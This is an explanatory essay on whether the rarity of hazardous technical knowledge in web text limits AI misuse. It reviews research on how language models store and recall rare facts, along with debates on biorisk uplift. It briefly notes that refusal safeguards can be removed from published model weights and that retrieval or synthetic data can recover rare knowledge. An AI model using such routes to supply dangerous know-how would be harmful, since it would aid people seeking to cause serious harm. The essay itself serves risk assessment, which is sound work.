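# Whether the rarity of dangerous technical knowledge in web text protects against AI misuse

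## What it means for dangerous knowledge to be rare in training data

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web, and the model learns most of its facts about the world at this stage. Some of that text touches on hazardous knowledge, which is technical know-how that would materially help someone cause serious biological, chemical or cyber harm. Much of this know-how is dual-use, since the same laboratory technique can serve a vaccine developer and an attacker.

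According to one argument, models rarely encounter detailed dangerous knowledge in training because it is scarce on the web, and they cannot pass on what they rarely encountered. On this view, the scarcity should limit how far models can help with misuse, even if nobody takes precautions. Such scarcity is accidental rarity, as opposed to the deliberate scarcity a developer creates by filtering documents out of a corpus. The argument assumes both that models fail to retain rare material and that a person who cannot get the material from a model's memory is less able to act on it. Either assumption could be false while the other holds.

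### How a model stores a fact

In 2019, researchers did not yet know how much factual knowledge language models held. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) compared the models with conventional databases of facts, and mentioned that the small public version of GPT-2 got less than 1% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Researchers now have a fairly detailed picture of how models learn and recall facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression, which turns the corpus into the model's parameters and loses some of the information. It distinguishes knowing a fact, which means being able to use it in other contexts, from only being able to reproduce a memorised sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". Drawing on earlier research, the paper also sketches how a model looks up a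 fact. Attention layers, which carry information between words, combine the parts of a name into one representation. Feed-forward layers then work much like a database, using that representation as the key to retrieve the associated facts. A final attention layer selects the fact that answers the question.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched facts enter this store. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and slipped passages about invented entities into its ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After each encounter the probability of the right answer jumped, and then it sank again as training went on with other text. If R is the share of the gain that the model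 still keeps (1 at the peak, 0 when the gain has gone), then between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak it changed by roughly

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

so each doubling of the elapsed time cost about the same slice. The decay constant a was usually smaller for paraphrased passages than for exact repeats.

Chang and colleagues extrapolate from these curves to hypothesize a "learnability threshold". On this hypothesis, if encounters with a fact are too far apart, the model loses the gain from one before the next and never learns the fact, however long it trains. That would explain how rarity could keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Their estimate of the threshold depends on the training set-up. When they cut the batch (the number of text sequences in each training step) from 2,048 to 128, the estimated point of complete forgetting came dozens of times sooner. A 7-billion-parameter model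 also gained more from each encounter than a 1-billion-parameter one.

Researchers measure rarity in two main ways. One is the relevant document count, which is the number of documents in the corpus that contain both the subject of a question and its answer. Facts with very low counts are called long-tail knowledge, and models are known to handle them badly. The other measure is the mixing ratio, which is the share of training tokens that comes from one dataset.

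A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when a user asks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The tests were closed-book, so the models had to answer from what they had stored. The paper counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as known if the model answered four separate questions about it. The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model work through intermediate steps before answering cut that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

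If hazardous know-how follows this pattern, a large model stores the rare facts but has difficulty recalling them, and extra computation recovers many of them. It may not follow the pattern, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, including its obscure articles, and page views are only a proxy for how often a fact occurs in a corpus.

How the rare text is worded also affects what a model learns from it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which small Qwen3 models were taught new facts either by repeating one sentence or through restatements, questions and implications. After plain repetition, scores were 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so many answers were roughly right but wrong in detail. With varied examples, the difference fell to 3–4 points. A technique that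 a single author described once is closer to the repeated sentence than to the varied examples, and a roughly right answer is often useless in technical work.

### Four things that "not in the data" can mean

The knowledge may be absent from all text because nobody has it yet. For example, before a railway has drawn up next year's timetable for a rural branch line, a model can't learn it in training or find it by searching, though it could work out a plausible one from distances and running times.

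Dangerous knowledge may be present in training data but rare. Suppose a transit line's timetable for the summer of 1974 survives only on one enthusiast's web page. The times are public, complete and correct. A model trained on that page once, among billions of others, will probably not retain them, but anyone who finds the page can read them in a minute.

Knowledge may be scattered across several documents. Whether a traveller in 1974 could get from a village to an island and back in a day depended on the train times, the ferry times and a notice about a closed bridge. If these are on different pages, no single page gives the answer. The same thing happens in science, as Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues explain in an OECD essay on "undiscovered public knowledge", a term that the information scientist Don Swanson coined in 1986. One article may report that a food changes some property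 of the blood, and another that the same property plays a part in a disease. Together they suggest that the food might help patients, a hypothesis that neither article contains. Early examples were the hypotheses that fish oil might treat Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, and that magnesium might prevent migraine.

Language models can sometimes combine such pieces during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It listed distances and directions between known cities and hidden ones with labels such as "City 50337". No document identified City 50337, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. Afterwards, the model could state that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable across the researchers' other tasks,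 especially in weaker models. The training data contained 5,045 statements about each hidden city, so the hints were scattered but not rare, and the experiment does not show whether a model could infer a fact from five documents.

Lastly, knowledge may be absent from text because nobody ever wrote it down, even though somebody could show a visitor how the thing works. Practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom record is called tacit knowledge. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins, a sociologist of science, recalls a type of laser that nobody managed to build from journal articles alone. The articles were good, but they did not mention that one electrical lead had to be very short. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the awkward metal frame that kept the lead short. Traditional crafts depend on the same kind of learning.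 EXARC, a network for experimental archaeology, describes a British survey that found four crafts extinct within a generation and seventeen more in critical danger, including clog making and swill basket making. Tacit knowledge can become text very quickly, though. The detail missing from the laser articles fits into one sentence, and Collins's account has now put it in print.

### From a document to an act

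A written fact contributes to harm through a model only after several steps. A document containing the fact enters the corpus, and training stores the fact in the model's parameters. The model then turns what it has stored into advice that is correct, complete enough and fitted to the user's situation. Finally, a person carries out the advice, which takes materials, equipment and skill. The four conditions interrupt this process at different steps.

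| Condition | Where it could protect | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from all text | At the start: no document exists | Original research, by people or by a capable model |
| Present but rare | Between document and stored fact, and between stored fact and advice | Larger models, more repetition, longer thinking, web search |
| Scattered in pieces | Between stored facts and advice: something has to join the pieces | A reader or a model that combines sources |
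| Never written down | At the start, and again at the act, which needs a detail that the advice lacks | A teacher, practice, or one person who writes it down |

Rarity seems to offer the least protection where a model can get a fact in another way. In retrieval, the model is given outside text while it answers, for example from a web search, so a single page is enough. Synthetic data is training text written by a model, often by rewriting or expanding source documents. It can turn one rare account into many varied ones, and in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, varied examples were what produced usable knowledge. Neither retrieval nor synthetic data supplies the hands-on skill that the final link requires.

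### Does the information add anything?

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) made an early case that language models would make dual-use knowledge easier to access. Unlike a search engine, he argued, a model can combine knowledge from many sources, explain complex material at a non-expert's level, and bring up variables the user did not know to ask about. He left open whether the models available at the time already taught such topics better than a search engine.

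The last of these most weakens the idea that obscurity protects against misuse, because people can only search for what they know to ask about. Electronics textbooks cover the inductance of a lead thoroughly, but the would-be laser builders had no reason to look it up because they did not know it was the problem. An adviser can remove that obstacle by asking how long the lead is, without revealing anything secret.

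Sandbrink extends the point to some tacit knowledge. He thinks AI laboratory assistants could lower the barriers posed by "weak" tacit knowledge, the small adjustments that practitioners could put into words but rarely document, and by "communal" knowledge, which is spread across several specialities. He expects them to help little with "somatic" skill, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette. He also notes that they may make difficult laboratory work look more achievable, so that more people try it. He calls many of these risks speculative and asks for controlled studies.

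Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the studies available a year later and reached the opposite conclusion. In their view, the risk depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available tools, such as ordinary search. None of the comparisons with internet access in their review had shown a statistically significant gain, and they concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk. They add that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, a well-equipped laboratory and specialist training, and some estimates they cite put the number of people worldwide with all three at about 30,000.

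Peppin and colleagues' point about the physical links holds whatever a model has learned. Their finding on uplift is more likely to become outdated, since it is based on a few small studies of GPT-4-generation models, and they call the research nascent.

Both this objection and the rarity argument are reassuring, but Peppin and colleagues rely on the information being easy to find already, while the rarity argument relies on it being scarce. The two can be combined to argue that a model adds nothing on common material, because search already supplies it, or on rare material, because the model never learned it. Neither argument covers text that is frequent enough for a large model to retain, at least in part, but too obscure or dispersed for a novice to find and assemble. Sandbrink's argument applies to exactly this material, and only measurement can settle how much of it there is.

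### Nobody is keeping it rare

People deliberately maintain the other barriers between hazardous knowledge and users. An authority that keeps a report secret decides what to withhold and guards it. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can test how often it still complies. But refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and Sandbrink points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can remove the safeguards. Developers can also filter chosen kinds of text out of the pretraining data, inspect what the filter removed, and run it again for the next model. *Connecting the Dots* warns that hints may survive in the remaining text.

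Accidental rarity shares one advantage with filtering. If a model never learned something, neither clever prompts nor removing its refusals will extract it. But nobody chose how rare the knowledge is, and nobody is responsible for checking or preserving that rarity. It can decrease when a new archive goes online, or when a developer raises the share of scientific papers in the mix to make a model better at chemistry. A developer might also choose a larger batch size purely to use its hardware efficiently, which on Chang and colleagues' account would let a model retain facts that appear less often in its training data.

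Developers and researchers can look for the effects of this rarity with a proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge that is related to a hazard but harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio is one such benchmark for biology. A low score applies only to the model tested, and the next model may score differently because it will be trained on a different corpus.

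## Trivia questions: how recall depends on the number of documents

The first strong evidence that rarity limits what a model can recall comes from trivia questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model answers a question correctly more often when more documents in its pretraining corpus are relevant to the question. Trivia questions suit this test because each has a short answer that a program can mark, and both the question and the answer usually name a person, place or thing that a program can search for in the corpus.

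### How to count relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents using entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a reference database. A plain word search would give poor counts because "Florence" can be a city or a woman, and some documents call Dante by his surname, Alighieri. The researchers ran the software over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took a machine with 128 processor cores about three weeks, and stored a list of the documents that mention each entity.

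They then ran the linker on the questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it finds Dante Alighieri in the question and Florence among the accepted answers. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared with the answer in the most documents. The relevant document count is the number of documents in which the linker found both entities. The researchers dropped questions with a count of zero because a linking error was the likely cause.

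A document can mention both names without answering the question. One of the paper's examples gives the architect's name and asks which New York building was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page may mention the architect and the Chrysler Building but leave out the record. To see how often this happens, the researchers read one randomly chosen counted document for each of 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant but not enough. The paper's precision figure of about 60% includes both groups. The check covered only counted documents, so it could not reveal any that the linker had missed.

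The researchers needed to count documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. They also tried counting documents that mention only the subject or only the answer. Accuracy rises with these counts overall, but the correlation disappears among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents.

### Ten points for every tenfold increase

The main tests used BLOOM, a family of open models with up to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo family, which goes up to 20 billion. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question, and the model's answer had to match an accepted answer exactly. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The trend was the same for GPT-Neo on TriviaQA and for both families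 on Natural Questions.

From 10 to 10,000 is three tenfold steps, and accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points, so each step was worth about 10. For a question with n relevant documents, n being between 10 and 10,000, that gives roughly

accuracy ≈ 25 + 10 · log₁₀(n/10)

Suppose a developer doubles a corpus by adding more text of the same kind, so that the number of documents relevant to each fact also doubles. A question with 10 relevant documents now has 20, and the expected accuracy rises by 10 · log₁₀(2), or about 3 points, from 25% to 28%. Making the original corpus five times as large adds about 7 points. The corpus would have to grow a thousandfold for the model to answer this question as reliably as it now answers one with 10,000 relevant documents.

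The trend line relating recall to document count is least reliable for the rarest facts. Most TriviaQA questions involve things that appear together in 100 to 100,000 documents, and the graphs omit groups of fewer than 500 questions. Hazardous know-how that appears in three or four documents is therefore at or beyond the edge of the measured range.

Kandpal and colleagues concluded that larger corpora would help little, and they doubted that more varied ones would do better. They counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in five datasets: Wikipedia, BLOOM's training corpus and three other collections drawn largely from the web. They then ranked the questions by this count within each dataset. The rank correlation between every pair of datasets was between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means the order is identical. So a fact that is obscure in one collection is usually obscure in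 the others, even though different teams gathered the collections in different ways.

This is mildly reassuring about accidental rarity, because a developer who switches from one general web collection to another is unlikely to pick up many facts that were scarce in the first. But the comparison covers only trivia facts. The ranking of technical facts by frequency could be quite different in a collection of specialist papers or manuals.

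### Whether rarity causes the failures

Models do worse on questions about obscure things, but those questions are unlikely to be confusing in themselves. The researchers checked this using Natural Questions items that five people had answered while able to read the relevant Wikipedia text, and marked one person's answers against the other four's. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suggest this is because questions about rare things are more often simple factual ones and the Wikipedia articles on them are shorter. Since the people could read the text, the comparison doesn't show that people remember obscure facts better than models do.

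For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of filtered web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, the first model had already done badly, and the second did about as badly.

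The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. That small difference is unlikely to explain a large drop, so the experiment is good evidence that the first model learned its answers from the documents. The evidence is weaker for rare facts than for common ones, because the first model knew few rare facts to begin with.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes why training has this effect. Every piece of text adjusts the model's parameters a little, and the expected total adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A common fact repeatedly moves the parameters in the same direction, while a rare one does so only occasionally and its effect fades in between, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Training also rewards guesses that are usually right. A model that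 has read little about a particular person from eighteenth-century France can often reduce its prediction error by predicting "peasant", which fits most people of that time and place, without learning anything about that person. Experiments with invented biographies test the hypothesis of a learnability threshold more cleanly than trivia questions can.

### Giving the model the right page

Kandpal and colleagues also ran open-book tests. In the first, they gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words surrounding the answer on the correct Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare questions, which the models now answered more accurately than common ones, as people had.

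The second test included finding the relevant text, as someone would have to do in practice. It used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by how well their words match a query, to give the models the three best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Accuracy improved at every level of rarity, again most on the rare questions. The search was slightly worse at finding rare answers, so rarity still had some effect.

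These models were small by present standards. They lacked the fact but could use it when it was provided. The test was also easier than an agent's task of searching the open web for a fact that appears on a single page, because Wikipedia is well organized and the researchers knew it contained the answers.

### A quadrillion parameters or a quintillion

The paper also forecasts how large a model would have to be to master rare facts without such help. The researchers plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay very close to a straight line (R² = 0.98), which the researchers extended far beyond the largest model. If the trend held, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match humans or a strong system trained specifically to answer questions.

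The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, one quadrillion (10¹⁵), for "competitive" accuracy on long-tail questions generally, without specifying a dataset or rival. The appendix shows that the required size varies between model families and question sets. Because accuracy rises so slowly with the logarithm of model size, a small change in the slope or the target accuracy multiplies the estimated size many times over, so a thousandfold gap between two estimates is not surprising. Both figures are imprecise but enormous, and anyone who relied on them in 2023 could have concluded that rare knowledge would stay out of reach for a very long time.

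Recent models already do well on difficult closed-book tests. By late 2024, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leading models scored too well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for those tests to separate them. The paper introduced a harder set, SimpleQA, on which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut this set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and faulty answers, and where they had a choice they kept questions that three leading models had got wrong. A typical question asks how many games a certain basketball player appeared in for his college team in the 2017–18 season. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% correctly and GPT-5 50.9%. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

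*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book set of 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, so the facts were available for training. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors on this set than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*AA-Omniscience*, from the model-benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is closer to technical work. It had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. By September, Artificial Analysis was reporting 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. The October version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Fable 5.1 scored 68% on the remaining questions.

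None of these models is likely to have close to a quadrillion parameters. Their developers keep the sizes secret, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts each model can recall. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. A quadrillion is more than sixty times the top of that range.

### Why the forecast looks too pessimistic

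The comparison is loose, because SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience do not group their questions by document count, and scores of 68% or 72% fall short of mastery. Still, several things have changed since BLOOM, and models far smaller than the forecast requires now answer most questions in sets that researchers built to be hard.

Recall improves with model size. Li tested models on 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 points. At that rate, going from BLOOM's 176 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion would add about 15 points. Better training methods seem to have contributed less. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size. BLOOM came out before that period, so the result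 doesn't rule out earlier improvements. The models that Kandpal and colleagues studied were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly in a single pass. Developers have since used far more text. A corpus a hundred times larger would add 20 points on the BLOOM curve if the number of relevant documents for each question grew in proportion.

The straight line may also have been the wrong shape. Li describes accuracy within a tier as an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat while models are too small, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. A line fitted to the flat beginning will greatly overestimate the model size needed for high scores. In the second most obscure tier, open-weight models gained only 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, yet GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. Li's method of sorting questions exaggerates this contrast. A question went into that tier only if a particular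 trillion-parameter model got it wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right, which guarantees low scores for many open models. But if the S-shape is even roughly right, slow progress on a class of rare facts is a poor reason to expect slow progress later.

BLOOM also had to answer immediately, whereas many newer models work through intermediate steps first. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of such models, the extra steps recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those it had not stored. Some of the knowledge that Kandpal and colleagues measured as missing may therefore have been stored but not recalled. This probably matters less for small models, which store fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the test facts, compared with 23% for one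 with 27 billion. Li found a smaller benefit from the extra steps, averaging 2.3 points over 30 models, partly because some models declined to answer more often when they used them. There was no benefit in the most obscure tier.

Kandpal and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer, whereas SimpleQA Verified has a second model mark the answers, and that model can accept a correct answer in different words.

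Refusals have the opposite effect, and can make a model seem to know less than it does. Claude Opus 4 scored only 19.2% on SimpleQA Verified, but Haas and colleagues report that it attempted just over a third of the questions and got 54.1% of those right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the same test, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that they were welcome to guess and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. A low closed-book score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

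Recall still drops sharply for the most obscure facts. In Li's most obscure tier, the best models scored 22–28%, and some of that was lucky guessing. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Recall still depends on rarity, as Kandpal and colleagues found, but in today's largest models it drops at much more obscure facts than it did in BLOOM.

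### One answer and many answers

A quiz answer is a single fact, and Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether document counts predict success at other kinds of task. Technical work usually requires getting many facts right at once. For example, someone restoring an old tower clock has to know such things as the alloys, the gear dimensions and the order of assembly, and one wrong value can stop the clock.

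If a model recalls each of k facts independently with probability p, it recalls all k with probability pᵏ.

| Recall of each fact | All of 5 right | All of 10 right | All of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |
| 55% | 5% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 72% | 19% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The first row is BLOOM's accuracy on questions with about 10 documents, and the third is Gemini 3 Pro's on SimpleQA Verified. On these figures, a model can do well at trivia and still almost always fail at a job that depends on ten obscure facts. This protection is fragile, because raising recall of each fact from 72% to 95% raises the chance of getting all ten right from 4% to 60%. A test that scored only whole tasks would show very little improvement until recall of each fact was already high, and then a large improvement.

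The calculation assumes independence, but documents that cover one detail of a subject tend to cover others, so a model that recalls one is more likely to recall the rest. In the extreme case, a model with 72% recall gets everything right about 72% of subjects and nothing right about the others, so its chance of getting ten facts about one subject right is 72% instead of 4%. Recall failures also cluster by type of question. Calderon and colleagues found more of them when a question runs in the opposite direction to the source text, as when a model is asked which band first played at a certain club and the source starts with the band.

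The formula also gives every fact the same p, though most tasks mix common knowledge with a few obscure details. If eight facts each have a 99% chance of being recalled correctly and two each have a 55% chance, the chance of getting all ten right is 28%. Nearly all the risk of failure comes from the two obscure facts, so their rarity provides almost all of the protection in a case like this.

People can also notice a mistake and ask again. If the second attempt were independent of the first, a recall rate of 72% would rise to 92%, and the chance of getting ten facts right would rise from 4% to 44%. The real gain is smaller, because a fact that the model never stored will probably be missing the second time as well, and some mistakes only show when the work is finished.

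The formula also overestimates how much a model can help, because a person needs to know how the facts fit together, and a list of correct answers doesn't supply that. In one study that Badhe and colleagues review, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. The models had the details of each case but lacked the specialist background to interpret them.

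How much the rarity of a fact protects against misuse depends heavily on whether a model that doesn't know the fact gives a wrong answer or none. A confident error can ruin a task without warning. Artificial Analysis found that, of the questions Gemini 4 Argon failed to get right on AA-Omniscience v1.1, it gave a wrong answer to only 4%, and for most of the others it gave a partial answer or none. Someone who gets nine correct facts and no answer for the tenth knows what to look up.

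## Invented biographies: why small models skip rare material and larger ones learn it

In the trivia experiments, recall rose gradually with the number of relevant documents. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a much sharper pattern in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. A model learned practically nothing below a certain frequency and a lot just above it. They mixed invented facts, all of one kind and equally common, into ordinary web text, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared and that no model could have learned it elsewhere.

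The facts came from short biographies of invented people, each giving a randomly chosen date of birth, city of birth, university, subject of study and employer. Whenever a biography came up in training, the researchers shuffled its five sentences and picked one of five wordings for each. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Random guessing scores 0.44%.

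The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used the architecture of Pythia, a family of open models. The mixing ratio, r, was the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. Most runs lasted 32 billion tokens, so at r = 0.1 a model would go through a set of 320,000 biographies about 100 times.

### A threshold in model size and a threshold in mixing ratio

The researchers first trained larger and larger models at a fixed ratio. Small models scored near zero. Past a certain size, accuracy quickly rose above 60%. At higher ratios, this rise began at a smaller model size.

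They then kept the size fixed and varied the ratio. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, gave these averages over three runs:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

When the ratio was 0.3 or lower, a 410-million-parameter model did no better than guessing, but it reached 80% at 0.4. Its threshold was higher than the smaller model's partly because it had four times as many biographies to learn, so each one appeared a quarter as often at any given ratio. The researchers also found thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained more briefly on far fewer biographies.

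Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With the ratio r at 0.2, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model still scored near zero. The number of steps this model needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r while r was above 0.4, and much faster at lower ratios. At 0.25, the model needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

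Gu and colleagues saw the same jump in the model's loss on held-out biographies, a continuous measure of how badly it predicts the text. The jump is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of strict marking, which can make steady progress look sudden because a nearly right answer scores zero.

The same effect appeared with simple procedures. In one test, models had to calculate the slope of a line through two points. A model could get 60% of new problems right after seeing fewer than 5% of all possible ones, so it must have learned a method. This matters because much technical know-how consists of procedures, though real ones are far more complicated.

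### Why a model with enough room learns nothing

The 70-million-parameter model was large enough to store the biographies. A fact with 200 equally likely values, such as the city of birth, takes log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits to record, and all five facts together take about 46. Recording them for 320,000 people takes roughly 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that models store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, the biographies would fill about 7 million parameters, a tenth of the model.

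Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to how training allocates capacity. Training reduces the model's total prediction error over the whole mixture, in which frequent text counts for more. Using capacity for web text brings diminishing returns, because the most common patterns reduce the error a lot and each finer pattern reduces it less. Using it for biographies brings a constant return, since every fact is equally frequent. The best way to allocate limited capacity is therefore like packing a knapsack, starting with the goods that are most valuable per kilogram and continuing until the bag is full.

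A small model stores no biographies because it runs out of capacity while using more of it on web text would still improve its predictions more. In a larger model, the benefit of using more capacity on web text eventually falls to that of using it on biographies. Any capacity beyond that point goes to the biographies until the model has stored all of them. The jump therefore starts at a definite model size and ends once the model has enough additional capacity to store all the biographies.

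The argument gives a formula for the threshold. Suppose a model of capacity M, trained on web text alone, has an error of C + A·M^(−α), where C is the part that no model can remove and A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then reduces the error by αA·M^(−(α+1)). If a biography fact makes up a fraction p of the biography data, a unit of capacity spent on such facts reduces the error on that data by p. Weighting each by its share of the mixture, biographies become worth learning when

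r·p > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−(α+1))

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the critical ratio follows a power law in model size:

r_threshold ∝ 1 / (p·M^(α+1))

The product r·p is the frequency of a single fact in the whole corpus, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Since α is positive, making the model ten times larger lowers this frequency by more than a factor of ten.

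To check the exponent, the researchers made some biographies much more common than others while keeping biographies at 1% of the tokens. For each model size, they recorded how rare a biography could be before accuracy fell below 80%. The fitted exponent across sizes was 1.152, reasonably close to the 1.283 that the theory predicted from how error on web text fell as models grew.

For example, the 70-million-parameter model was just starting to learn at a ratio of 0.3, when each of the 320,000 biographies made up about one part in a million of the training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters is 100 times as large, and 100^1.152 is about 200, so its threshold would be about one part in 200 million. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a 100-token biography would have to appear roughly 10,000 times for the small model to start learning it, and roughly 50 times for the large one. With the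 theoretical exponent, the large model's figure drops to 27.

These figures are only rough, because the formula doesn't transfer well between experiments. It predicts a threshold below 0.2 for the 410-million-parameter model, even after allowing for the extra biographies, but that model scored no better than guessing at a ratio of 0.3. The formula describes a fully trained model, which may account for some of the difference. But when the researchers trained this model four times as long at a ratio of 0.2, it scored near zero.

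Some evidence supports the power law outside invented data. Gu and colleagues tested released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions about real people and things, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Larger models answered reliably about less popular subjects, and the relationship between model size and popularity was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though the slope differed between model families. The researchers used the overall trend to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers and got 514 billion parameters, with a range from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

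### Common text also overwrites rare lessons

Capacity allocation describes the end result of ideal training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what happens during training. They trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with two invented tasks: comparing arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and a kind of clock arithmetic. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also correctly answered examples they had not seen in training.

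A small model learned a little from each example of a rare task, but updates from common text then changed the same parameters and undid that learning before the next example. A larger model has already learned the common text well, so that text produces weaker updates and the model retains more of what it learned from the rare example. Huang and colleagues checked this in the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. In a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text changed those neurons in directions almost unrelated to the task, while in a 20-million-parameter model the changes often happened to interfere with it.

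This gives a mechanism for the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured, and it is compatible with the knapsack account. Huang and colleagues also used a simplified mathematical model to derive a rule that a network keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and importance to the task. They present interference as one of several causes, and they did not test models above 4 billion parameters.

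### What a small test model can miss

A full training run is expensive, so developers often try out a data mixture on small models first. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain of data may reveal little or nothing about how a larger one will perform. If a developer trained a model just below the critical size on a mixture containing their invented biographies, the model would only guess at the details, and its loss would give little indication that a somewhat larger model trained on the same mixture could learn most of them.

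The same could happen with hazardous knowledge. If a small model scores at chance on a proxy benchmark such as WMDP-Bio, the relevant text may be missing from the corpus, or it may be just too rare for that model to learn. A larger model would still fail in the first case but not in the second. A developer could better distinguish the two cases by adding harmless invented facts at about the same frequency as the text of concern, training models of several sizes, and seeing at what size they start to learn those facts. These studies did not try this with hazardous material, and it would require a good estimate of how common that material is.

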